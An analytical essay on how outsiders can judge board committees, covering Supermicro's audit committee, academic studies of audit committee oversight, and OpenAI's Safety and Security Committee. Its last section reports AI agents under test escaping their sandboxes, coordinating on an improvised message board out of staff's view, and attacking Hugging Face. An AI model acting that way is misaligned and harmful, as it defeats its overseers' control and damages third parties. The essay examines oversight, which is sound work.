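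The two sides were answering somewhat different questions, so both could have acted reasonably. If the evidence left a 20% chance that executives were hiding something important, an investigator looking for misconduct could truthfully report that she had found none, but an auditor would be reckless to sign the accounts.

The detailed findings are also more critical than the headline conclusion. Management had rehired nine people who resigned after the 2017 investigation and did not always promptly tell the audit committee or the auditor. In June 2024 it engaged a former finance chief as a consultant without telling EY first. The special committee found no bad faith but held the current finance chief, David Weigand, who was also the chief compliance officer, primarily responsible for these lapses.

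The nine had left after the audit committee's own inquiry, so the committee would have wanted to know that they were back. A committee can be independent of management and still depend on it for such news. The special committee's conclusion that the audit committee "generally provided proper oversight" could be true even if the audit committee's members learned some important things late.

### Who chose the investigators

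The special committee had one member, Susie Giordano, a lawyer whom the board had appointed as a director in August 2024 to lead the review. She had no past decisions at Supermicro to defend, and she engaged her own law firm and forensic accountants. But the board that appointed her included Liang, whose management she was about to investigate, and Liaw, who had left the company after the earlier accounting trouble and rejoined the board in December 2023. They may have stayed out of choosing her. The committee also had no second member who could dissent from its report, and outsiders have only the company's summary of that report.

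EY also had its own interests to protect. By resigning it gave up its fees, but it avoided the much greater risk of approving accounts that might later prove false. Hindenburg Research, which bet on falls in share prices, had published a highly critical report on Supermicro in August. An auditor in this position might leave over a suspicion it could not prove. Still, accounting firms rarely abandon a large client during an audit, so the resignation is good evidence that EY's doubts were sincere.

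On 5 November, Supermicro published an interim statement from the special committee that the audit committee had acted independently. On 18 November, two weeks before the final findings came out, the audit committee appointed BDO as the new auditor. US law requires the audit committee to choose the auditor, so the directors whose statements EY would not accept chose EY's successor. BDO's willingness to take the job suggests that it found the directors credible, but it was also gaining a large client.

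### The indictment of a director

Giordano's review also covered exports, because the United States restricts sales of advanced computing hardware to some countries. It examined 11 export transactions that EY had noted, along with emails and documents from 34 people. It found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get around the restrictions or knew that products might be diverted to a prohibited buyer.

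In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Liaw and two other people over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of hardware containing Nvidia chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme was fully under way five months after Liaw rejoined the board, which would mean that it was operating while Giordano investigated. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. The indictment does not name Supermicro as a defendant.

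If a jury convicts him, the 2024 review will have found no misconduct by a board that included the leader of a smuggling ring. That would not prove Giordano was careless. If 5% of a company's export sales ended up with forbidden buyers, a random sample of 11 sales would miss all of them 57% of the time. EY presumably had reasons for choosing its 11, so the odds of including a diverted sale may have been better. But a diverted sale can look proper on paper if the buyer lies about the destination.

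The board ordered a second investigation after the indictment. Scott Angel, the lead independent director and a former Deloitte audit partner, ran it with Tally Liu, the chair of the audit committee. According to Supermicro, the law firm and the forensic accountants reported directly to both men. In 2024 the board had brought in a newcomer because its existing directors were under examination. This time, Liu would have been investigating his own committee if its weak oversight had helped the alleged scheme go unnoticed.

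Supermicro (2026) announced the results of the investigation in August. The investigation found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme, and it did not find that the company had directly sold restricted products to buyers it knew to be prohibited. As worded, these findings do not cover Liaw, who had left, or sales through intermediaries. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. The announced findings did not include an assessment of the audit committee.

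### What an outsider can conclude

The evidence so far favours Supermicro on the accounts themselves. The company filed its delayed annual report in February 2025 and said it did not expect to restate earlier results, and the second investigation found no reason to distrust its published accounts. This gives the special committee some support, although the authorities are still investigating. CFO Dive reported a Justice Department subpoena from late 2024, and a federal grand jury issued another in 2026.

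The directors' independence from Liang is harder to judge, and the best public evidence is the changes they made. The special committee recommended that the company appoint a new finance chief "at the soonest practicable time". The board adopted all the committee's recommendations in November 2024 and began a search, but Gerut found that Weigand was still finance chief 20 months later.

There may be an innocent explanation for the failure to replace the finance chief, since few experienced finance chiefs want to join a company that prosecutors are investigating. The board carried out other recommendations. It promoted the corporate controller to chief accounting officer at once, and by 2026 the company had a general counsel and a chief compliance officer. But the recommendation to replace the finance chief, which would have done the most to change who briefs the audit committee, remained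 unfulfilled.

An outsider can reasonably believe both that the audit committee members were honest and that EY was right to leave. We do not know whether the members ever refused Liang anything.

### Financial experts under powerful chief executives

In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) tested whether audit committees become less effective as chief executives become more powerful. Every company in their sample had a fully independent audit committee, so they looked at whether members had financial expertise rather than whether they were independent. They combined ten characteristics of each chief executive into an index of power and used weaknesses in a company's internal controls as a sign of poor monitoring.

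Where the chief executive had little power, companies with more expertise on the committee had fewer control weaknesses. This association weakened steadily as the chief executive's power increased, and it disappeared when that power was high enough. The effect is large in relative terms because it removes the whole apparent benefit of expertise.

In a simple equation for this pattern, the difference that expertise makes to the chance of a control weakness is *b* + *dP*, where *P* is the chief executive's power on a scale from 0 to 10. If *b* is −6 percentage points and *d* is 1 point, both invented values, expertise goes with a 6-point lower chance of a weakness when the chief executive scores 0, a 3-point lower chance at 3, and the same chance as without it at 6. An investor who looked only at the members' qualifications would see no difference between these companies.

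The pattern was stronger where chief executives profited more from trading in their own company's shares. This fits the idea that powerful chief executives do the most harm when they stand to gain from weak monitoring.

But powerful chief executives are not randomly distributed across companies. Founders often run fast-growing companies, and rapid growth strains controls no matter who is in charge. Supermicro's quarterly sales rose from $2.1 billion to $5.9 billion in a single year. Experts on the committee may be unable to keep up with growth like that, and researchers would then blame the chief executive's power for a failure that growth caused. Researchers can adjust for sales growth, but not for everything else that makes a founder's company unusual.

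Companies with powerful chief executives may also have different experts on their audit committees. Lisic and colleagues report that the chief executive's involvement in selecting directors does not explain their results, but chief executives can also influence appointments informally. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023) found that effective accounting experts were less likely to chair the audit committee under a powerful chief executive. Its evidence suggests that chief executives exert this influence informally, such as through social ties with the directors who choose nominees. It found no sign that the experts were avoiding such companies. Where effective experts were absent, powerful chief executives tended to use accounting discretion to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts, much as the pump company's finance chief would by reporting $192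 million.

Researchers can also count only the control weaknesses that somebody finds and reports. Bruynseels and Cardinaels found that when committee members were friends of the chief executive, auditors put in less effort and were less likely to report serious control weaknesses, or reported them late (summarised in CPA Practice Advisor, 2014). Fewer reported weaknesses were a bad sign in that study, whereas Lisic and colleagues treat them as a good one. Either reading can be right, depending on the company, so a low count at any one company is ambiguous. If powerful chief executives suppress reports of weaknesses, comparisons that rely on those reports will make some of their companies look better than they are.

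I still trust the changing pattern more than a simple comparison of companies with and without experts, because it has fewer alternative explanations.

### Family companies in Bangladesh

In *Symbolism as practice*, Ahmed and Uddin (2023) describe in detail how a powerful executive neutralises a capable committee, which statistics like these do not show. They studied eight large companies listed on the Dhaka Stock Exchange. The founders' families ran these companies despite owning only 37% of the shares on average. The researchers conducted 27 interviews in 2013 and 2016 with family directors, independent committee members, managers, auditors and regulators, and read agendas, minutes and some confidential documents. Bangladesh had made audit committees mandatory in 2012, but only one member, the chair, had to be independent.

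The study draws on the philosopher Theodore Schatzki's idea of practice memory. People learn what is acceptable to say and do by taking part in an activity, and these habits can outlast a change in the rules. A professor who joins a family company's audit committee may know that the governance code calls for scepticism but soon learn that nobody there questions the family.

Family directors worked skilfully to keep audit committees ceremonial. Business associations lobbied regulators over the rules on directors. Inside the companies, the families kept the committees' terms of reference vague and left the appointment of auditors to an executive committee they controlled. Management set the agenda, meetings preferably lasted no more than an hour, and a company secretary made sure the papers were "ready to sign in one go". The founder of one group said that the family selected members "who will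 listen to us".

The families defended all this by arguing that owners already monitor management closely. Agency theory gives the argument some support, since a family with 37% of the shares loses a lot if managers waste money. But the argument fails when the family is the other party to a deal. If the listed company pays £10 million too much to a supplier that the family owns outright, the family loses £3.7 million through its shares and gains £10 million through the supplier. Other shareholders lose the remaining £6.3 million.

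Supermicro's special committee checked whether the company had properly disclosed its dealings with related parties, from which it bought $240 million of goods and services in one quarter of 2024. A company can properly disclose such purchases and still pay unfair prices.

The independent members in Bangladesh had a bigger problem than a lack of expertise. Several were academics or former officials, and one chair objected to how management was capitalising borrowing costs (adding interest to the value of an asset instead of counting it as an expense straight away, which raises current profit). He understood the issue and was in a strong position to raise it because an institutional investor had nominated him. But he was the only outsider in the room, and the company accepted none of his recommendations.

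He needed allies who could outvote the insiders, or somewhere else to take the dispute. The code let a committee report management to the regulator for unreasonably ignoring its advice, but another chair doubted that the regulator was willing or able to act. Members also needed information that the family could not block. At one company, a confidential code barred internal control staff from reporting anything to the audit committee without the consent of the chief executive, who was the founder's son. If the pump company had such a rule, its chief executive could block the committee chair's request for twelve quarters of return rates.

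Sarbanes-Oxley gives American committees more of these resources, but it cannot make members willing to use them. In Bangladesh, a member typically received no more than about £150 per meeting, and the chairs said they served for prestige and a sense of belonging. A member who serves for these reasons has little to gain from annoying the family that invited him.

The Bangladeshi committees may have improved since. Some had met only once or twice by the first interviews, and one chair thought it too harsh to call them dysfunctional because transparency was improving. The researchers could not observe any meetings, so they too depended on what participants told them. But some of the admissions are hard to dismiss. An accounting professor recalled that the regulator had fined him when a company whose audit committee he chaired failed to report its interim results. The chief executive, an old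 school friend, took care of the fine so that he did not have to pay.

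## What outsiders can learn about a committee's work

Supermicro's shareholders learned about their audit committee's conduct only because an auditor resigned and the company published a summary of the review that followed. In an ordinary year, US investors have little more than the proxy statement, which a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, and they generally cannot tell from it whether a committee is probing or ceremonial. Regulators can judge this somewhat better, mainly because they can demand documents that investors never see.

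In a short report in the proxy statement, the audit committee must say whether it discussed the accounts with management, discussed certain required matters with the auditor, received the auditor's written statement about its independence, and recommended including the accounts in the annual report. Enron's audit committee could probably have said yes to all four in early 2001, so these answers alone don't show outsiders that a committee's oversight was substantive.

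### How the standard wording survives

In *Imitation without Intention*, Cunningham, Stein and colleagues (2025) asked why most companies add so little to this. They interviewed 30 audit committee members from 29 US listed companies, five people who prepare disclosures, and 14 members of the investment community, including analysts, pension funds and proxy advisers (firms that advise investors how to vote).

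Management writes the first draft, usually starting in the fourth quarter. One or two people, such as the company's chief lawyer or corporate secretary, start with last year's text and check whether the rules have changed. They send the directors a questionnaire about their biographies and the committee's main duties, and some also compare the text with what other companies publish. The committee then reviews the full draft and approves it, typically at a year-end meeting. Just over half of the members said they suggested changes during the year, and the rest were not actively involved.

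Management therefore drafts the committee's public account of how it oversees management. But this is probably not the main obstacle, because interviewees said that the committee could insist on an addition and that one determined chair or lawyer could usually get one.

The process favours old wording mostly because it is safe. Lawyers have already approved last year's sentence, while somebody has to write, check and defend a new one. Committees also waited to disclose a new responsibility until they knew the risk was significant and would stay with them. An investor may therefore first read about a committee's work on cybersecurity long after the work began.

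Thirteen of the 29 companies disclosed only what the SEC required. One chair in this group called anything more "overkill". Another 14 added voluntary material taken from their peers or from wording recommended by the Center for Audit Quality and the large accounting firms. A lawyer who prepared one company's disclosures did not want to be the first or the last to say something. Outsiders who read a sentence added for this reason learn more about what other companies disclose than about the committee's own work.

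The researchers asked committee members what they would gain or risk by disclosing more. The table shows how many gave each answer, out of 13 in each group.

| Answer | Disclosed the minimum | Followed peers |
|---|---|---|
| It could invite lawsuits | 7 | 5 |
| Readers could misinterpret it | 6 | 3 |
| Important facts could get lost in the detail | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody would use it | 5 | 2 |
| Lawsuits are not a primary concern | 2 | 5 |
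| It would bring no benefit | 4 | 1 |

The groups are too small for any single difference to mean much, but members who disclosed the minimum were generally more pessimistic. They may also have answered partly to excuse a decision the company had already made.

### Why investors stay silent

One chair had served on listed companies' boards for almost 20 years without hearing a question from an investor or analyst about the audit committee's report. Some members concluded that investors were satisfied, and others that they were uninterested.

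Investors, however, said that the reports gave them too little to ask about and that committee members were hard to reach. They said companies saved meetings for their largest shareholders, and company lawyers insisted on attending or answered on the committee's behalf. The committees were waiting for questions before they disclosed more, but investors needed more disclosure to ask good ones. The FRC's *Reporting of Audit Committees* (2013) records much the same problem in Britain.

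The American investors wanted to know why a committee's directors suited the company's particular risks, and what they had done to keep their knowledge current. They also wanted a clear account of which risks the committee oversaw and what had changed during the year, and some sense of how the committee worked. A proxy adviser pointed out that companies disclose how often the committee met, but not how long the meetings lasted, what was on the agenda or how engaged the members were.

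The investors wanted these disclosures available in case something went wrong, but admitted that they would not read them closely in a normal year. Asking for them was easy because somebody else had to produce them. One institutional investor declined to be interviewed because it left the whole subject to its proxy adviser. Committees therefore have some reason to doubt that anyone reads their disclosures.

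Only two of the 29 companies had rewritten their disclosures after the committee's chair sought investors' views, even though the researchers had deliberately looked for such companies. One chair learned at a conference that investors did not want to have to assume what the committee did. The chair then worked through the Center for Audit Quality's list and expanded the disclosure from two paragraphs to two and a half pages. The response was sincere, but companies that merely copy their peers use the same list, so a reader might not notice the difference. The other company writes a more original disclosure, which describes each year the main risks the committee focused on and what members did about them, such as which managers they met and what training they took.

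The length of a disclosure is a poor guide to the quality of oversight. Cunningham and colleagues describe a study by Downes and others in which companies that disclosed their committee's role in choosing the audit partner had fewer restatements after a change of partner. But Sahyoun and Magnan found that banks disclosed more when they did more to manage their reported earnings. The interviews also suggested that most members at companies with minimal disclosures took their duties seriously, so minimal disclosure is weak evidence that a committee is ceremonial.

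### Saying what the committee did

The FRC advised committee chairs to "say what you did (not just what you do)". A standard sentence for the pump company would be "The committee reviews significant accounting estimates and discusses them with management and the external auditor." This would be true whether the meeting was ceremonial or substantive, and it would be true at almost any other listed company. Changing "reviews" to "reviewed" would technically follow the advice but add almost no information.

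A more revealing version would be: "We obtained quarterly return rates from internal audit and found that returns had risen to about 8% since distributors received more generous terms. Management then raised its estimate from 4% to 8%, which reduced revenue by $8 million." The FRC also suggested that committees quantify an issue, identify the assumption involved, name their sources of evidence and state the outcome. This version does all four. The committee in the ceremonial case would be lying if it wrote this, and both the auditor and the head of internal audit would know that.

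The tone of a report is much easier to copy than its facts. Brennan and Kirwan noticed that the FRC's examples used "examined" rather than "reviewed" and included statements that the committee was comfortable. A company's lawyer could make both changes in a few minutes without the committee doing anything differently.

The FRC had also changed the standards for British auditors, who now had to state in their own report if the committee's report did not appropriately address matters they had raised with it. This makes it harder for a committee to leave out a major dispute. It helps less if the auditor gave way early and never told the committee about the dispute.

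*What do audit committees do?* (Al-Shaer, Malik and Zaman, 2021) analysed 648 audit committee reports from the 350 largest British listed companies in 2013 and 2014. Nearly all mentioned reviewing the financial statements, 44% mentioned reviewing revenue recognition and 27% mentioned fraud and crime. Few committees said they had investigated anything, and most of the wording was general. Some of the reports probably came out too early to reflect the FRC's advice. The analysis also cannot show whether a committee that reported no investigation had carried one out.

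Some companies told the FRC that being open could put them at a disadvantage against companies that disclosed less. Investors who read the revealing version of the pump company's disclosure, for example, learn that the finance chief's first estimate was half of what it should have been. A competitor whose committee approved a similar estimate without examining it would appear better run, at least until customers returned its pumps. This worry would fade if most companies published such details, but it gives each company a reason to wait for others to go first.

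### What heads of internal audit told researchers

A head of internal audit sees far more than an investor, and could in principle judge the committee from inside. In 2019, Lauren Cunningham and Sarah Stein, who worked on the disclosure study, joined Christie Hayne and Terry Neal to interview 29 heads of internal audit at US listed companies. *The Evaluation of Corporate Governance* (Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the interviews. The researchers asked how companies evaluated their governance as a whole, from the board down to the conduct of ordinary employees.

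The researchers had expected well-developed evaluations, but five of the 29 admitted that their company's were weak or nonexistent, and one, at a Fortune 500 company, said the process had a "mom 'n' pop" feel. All five companies had mentioned evaluating their governance policies in public filings. The other companies did real work on parts of an evaluation, such as checking minutes against a committee's charter or testing how quickly someone followed up hotline complaints, but never reached an overall conclusion. The researchers regard both patterns as forms of decoupling. The published version, *Challenges in Evaluating Corporate Governance*, describes current practice as "often piecemeal".

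Of the 28 interviewees who were asked, 20 mentioned that boards evaluated themselves, but some of these interviewees never saw the results. One interviewee thought an evaluator should be suspicious of directors who gave themselves five out of five on everything and wrote no comments.

The interviewees seem to have the skill to evaluate governance. When the researchers asked them to imagine evaluating another company with unlimited time and money, they described thorough and practical reviews. The obstacles they named most often at their own companies were that governance was subjective and hard to measure (15 of 29) and that management and the board had to be willing to take part (13). Eight said it was hard to tell management and the board about their failings. "Who wants to tell the board they're not doing what they should do?" one asked. *Evaluating Corporate Governance* (Cunningham, Hayne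 and colleagues, 2025) later used the interviews to propose principles for governance reviews.

Executives usually evaluate heads of internal audit and influence their pay. All 25 heads who were asked said that they generally took a problem to management before taking it to the committee. This lets managers correct mistakes, but it also lets them interfere. Executives had asked some of the heads to soften the wording, to release bad news gradually, or to wait until management had fixed the problem. One raised an issue with management and was moved out of internal audit before the next opportunity to tell the committee.

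Some found ways around this. One privately asked the committee chair to raise a question in the meeting, because executives could hardly blame someone for answering the chair. Another discovered the night before a board meeting that an issue was missing from the papers and left an envelope with the details at the chair's seat.

The interviewees were volunteers or people the researchers recruited through their contacts, and the interviews concern governance in general more than audit committees. People who oversee a company's controls may also think that companies should spend more on evaluating those controls. Still, the interviewees admitted gaps in an area they are supposed to cover under their own professional standards, which makes the admissions fairly credible.

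### The case for confidentiality

The best reason to keep a committee's discussions private is that people may speak more freely. Runic's committee chair attributed Spira's exclusion from meetings to the borderline judgments members had to make. A member may keep a tentative suspicion to herself if she expects to see it in the annual report, and an audit partner may hesitate to call an estimate aggressive if the remark could end up in a newspaper.

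This is plausible but hard to test, since researchers cannot attend closed meetings and so cannot easily compare them with open ones. It is also a better argument for withholding what people said than what the committee did. The pump company can disclose that the estimate rose from 4% to 8% without revealing who doubted the finance chief or what they said.

Even this limited disclosure could change behaviour in good and bad ways. A finance chief who knows that investors will hear about every correction has more reason to propose 8% from the start, but also more reason to press the auditor to agree to 4% before the committee meets. If investors began to count corrections as a sign of good oversight, he could even propose an obviously low estimate so that the committee could be seen to raise it.

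The FRC did not expect committees to publish anything they thought would harm the company, such as details of a negotiation in progress. If the pump company is being sued over a faulty valve, publishing the amount it expects to pay would help the other side. A committee could abuse this exception, but it could also describe the matter once the case is over.

The American committee members most often objected to detailed disclosure because they feared lawsuits. One called it a "roadmap for litigation". Another worried that if the committee listed many risks and missed one, shareholders would ask why it had been left out. The people who prepared the disclosures also took the risk of lawsuits seriously, but they were less alarmed. They thought it arose mainly when a company exaggerated or got something wrong. Their view probably deserves more weight on this point, since they included lawyers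 and knew how the company checked its wording.

Investors thought that detailed disclosure could also protect directors by showing that they had taken reasonable steps before a failure. This seems right for committees that did the work, but an accurate description of a ceremonial committee's work would put its directors at risk, so the lawyers' advice to say little would be sound.

### Minutes, observation and inspections

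If committees will not publish more, outsiders could look for other evidence, most obviously minutes. These were valuable after Enron's collapse because investigators could read them alongside the papers. But one person who prepared disclosures said that records such as minutes were what would really save a company in a lawsuit, and people who write minutes with a court in mind have a reason to record diligence and leave out confusion. Minutes also leave out what happened before the meeting. One head of internal audit warned that after enough pre-meetings the formal meeting could be a "rubber stamp job", with the real challenge taking place elsewhere.

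An observer in the room could hear the tone of an answer and see who stayed silent, but several heads of internal audit doubted that people would behave normally with an evaluator watching. An observer would also have misread the meeting at which the chair asked the question that the head of internal audit had planted in a private conversation beforehand, because the question would have seemed to be the chair's own. The committee was still doing its job, but attending more meetings would not have shown how, since the important step was that private conversation.

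Regulators can learn about a committee's work by interviewing its chair. The FRC commissioned interviews with 54 chairs, who led the committees of 73 companies, according to Anthony and Harunah's *Findings of the FRC's Audit Committee research point towards audit sector reform*. The chairs were inconsistent about what makes a good audit. Board Agenda's *Evidence builds for introduction of new audit committee standards* (2020) reports a concern that committees challenge auditors' plans but press them less on their findings. This distinction is useful because a disputed estimate would appear in the findings. But the interviews have the usual limits of self-report, even though a regulator commissioned them.

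Audit inspectors can learn more by reading the auditor's files, but their job is to judge the audit, and they look at only some companies each year. The files do not show what members said after the auditor left the room. The PCAOB's public reports do not name the companies whose audits it inspected, so an investor cannot use them to judge a particular committee.

Industry regulation may also help. In the interviews with heads of internal audit, those in highly regulated industries such as banking described an average of 5.0 kinds of governance evaluation, compared with 3.6 elsewhere, and all five who admitted to weak evaluations worked outside those industries. This suggests that companies evaluate governance in more ways when a regulator is likely to look, but not necessarily that they do it better, since the additional evaluations could be ceremonial.

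A proxy adviser told Cunningham and colleagues that substandard committees become apparent only after a failure such as a restatement or scandal, and even then only to a certain degree. This evidence comes too late for the shareholders who lost money in the failure. It also misses weak committees at companies with honest managers, and it can reflect unfairly on a good committee that someone deceived.

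One head of internal audit suggested following a single incident through the company, which is probably the most informative method for anyone with access. At the pump company, an inspector could start with the decision to give distributors better terms and ask when the finance staff learned of it, when returns began to rise, who told the auditor, and what the committee did once it knew. The answers would come from several people and from records that nobody had written for the committee. But she would have to know that the terms had changed, and if nobody at the company had connected the change with the returns, there might be no recorded incident to follow.

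## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, pieced together in some detail what engineers had noticed and when, but could not establish whether the board's Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

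The Safety and Security Committee does for OpenAI's models roughly what an audit committee does for a company's accounts. Staff do the work, executives report on it, and a few part-time directors decide whether to accept those reports. The public evidence consists mostly of company announcements, agreements with two states and the chair's testimony in a lawsuit, so the committee's formal powers are much clearer than how it works in practice.

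### From advice to a power to halt

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024 as an advisory body led by four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and advise the full board. OpenAI said it would also consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Six of the nine original members worked for the company, so the committee would have failed any independence test that audit committees face.

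The committee's review recommended independent oversight, and the board agreed. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the chief executive had left the committee that September. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. His research focuses on AI safety and model robustness, according to OpenAI (2024). The other members named in *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) were D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

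OpenAI said that the committee, "along with the full board", would oversee model launches and could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. This wording left some doubt about whether the committee could act alone. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay as the committee's own.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit now controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their not objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains similar ones.

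Under these terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. California's terms also call for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. An audit committee has no comparable power over a company's products.

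The committee's independence is more mixed. According to Not For Private Gain, in early September 2026 Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The other three committee members named in 2024 were still directors of both. Quora is a major OpenAI customer, which gives D'Angelo a business interest in the company he oversees. Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on fees would probably not cover this, because Quora pays OpenAI rather than the reverse.

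Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Such public criticism would be unusual from a new audit committee member, few of whom start by criticising the company's accounts. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, so he resembles Glengarry's committee chair, who had close ties to the company from his past job there but also knew where problems were likely to be.

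### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence of substantive oversight comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an early investor, alleged that the company had betrayed its nonprofit origins. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for information before a final review had led to delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

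In October 2025 a critic, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's account partly answers this criticism. He described directors changing what management did, which is the most direct sign of substantive oversight.

However, the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed anything besides the launch date. A two-day delay to finish a report is very different from a six-week delay to build a missing safeguard. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that caused little disruption. OpenAI stood to benefit from evidence that its nonprofit had real authority, but Kolter testified under oath, and company records could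 have contradicted him.

### What reaches the committee

At Runic, the finance chief considered the agenda his most powerful tool for controlling a meeting. OpenAI has not disclosed who drafts the Safety and Security Committee's agenda, whether Kolter can add items without asking executives, or how it decides which releases are major enough to review. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI has not published the approval contract or its interpretation of "safety and security". Whoever decides which subjects fall within that phrase has some control over the agenda.

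OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, normally leaves decisions to management. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. This division of labour is reasonable because part-time directors should not be reviewing every test. But the committee could end up like the British audit committees that took no part in many discussions of accounting issues. Its most valuable work would be reviewing recommendations that executives had rejected.

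The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to decide what directors should hear. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that agents in separate sandboxes were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

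Some of these events probably looked like routine engineering problems at the time, as a few returned pumps would to the pump company's warehouse staff. The decision of 27 June was different because someone weighed a possible danger and let the test continue. A committee that reviewed only releases would have missed it, since nobody was asking to release anything. OpenAI's committee also has authority over development, so it could have required reports of such incidents, but we do not know whether it did.

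OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee the investigation. Kolter also has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive whatever safety information its directors receive. This makes it harder for executives to give the company's board and the safety committee different accounts, but it does not help if they withhold information from both.

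An older episode suggests that executives can also disagree about whether a model needs a review at all. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes sworn testimony in which Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. She did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one witness's account, and the board was separate from the directors' committee, but a committee with the power to halt releases can do little about a model that never comes up for review.

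### How much time the members have

OpenAI has not disclosed how often the committee meets or for how long. All its members are part-time, and Kolter also runs a university department. Audit committee chairs often do most of their work outside meetings, so even a list of meeting dates might show only part of his workload.

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating, and the company released it within days. The committee may have been studying the evidence for weeks by then, so the announcement dates do not prove that its review was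 rushed.

In the same quarter, between July and September, OpenAI also investigated the Hugging Face attack and decided what to do with a successor to Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra. If the committee had met for 148 minutes that quarter, the average for American audit committees, it would have had about 49 minutes each for Astra, the attack and the successor.

Audit committees know when the next accounts are due, but AI models are not finished on a fixed schedule, so a safety committee has less use for an annual calendar and more need for special meetings. It can also ask for more time, whereas a company must file its accounts by a legal deadline. Kolter testified that requests for more data had delayed models, which suggests that the committee has sometimes obtained extra time this way. Members could still feel pressure to limit such requests, because each delay may help a competitor.

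Directors could not handle an emergency themselves, however long they met. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The committee can be useful before an emergency by asking who may give that order and what would make them hesitate.

### Who briefs the committee

OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee would also receive regular reports on models before and after release and have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. OpenAI has not disclosed who chooses these representatives or whether executives are present when they meet the committee.

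Dependence on management is probably a bigger problem here than in accounting, because much of the evidence is new and hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI's staff give a model 50 hacking tasks. It completes 12 with ordinary tools, but 31 after an engineer spends a week improving the tools. Reporting only the 12 in a briefing would be accurate but misleading, much like the pump company's three-year average. Kolter or Christiano would probably ask how hard the testers had tried. A retired general or a lawyer might not, although either could learn to.

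The committee has a strong claim to independent help. Under California's terms, the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. An audit committee has a similar right to company money for its own advisers. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of any dispute.

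Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. When the restructuring took effect, OpenAI did not answer a journalist's request for details of how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The committee may borrow the company's employees, which would give it expertise but little independence from their managers.

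Employees could be an independent source of information if they felt free to talk. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press or working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni said he had talked to both executives and board members about his work on keeping models' reasoning readable.

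The letter gives only one side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss them. But the letter contains evidence that at least one researcher could reach directors, and that others might now hesitate to try. Heads of internal audit described a similar problem, and one had lost their job after raising an issue with management. A right to speak to the committee is less useful if employees believe that using it could end their careers.

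Outside testers offer another check. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This is encouraging because the dismissed researchers had worried that OpenAI might use their departure to end its work with METR.

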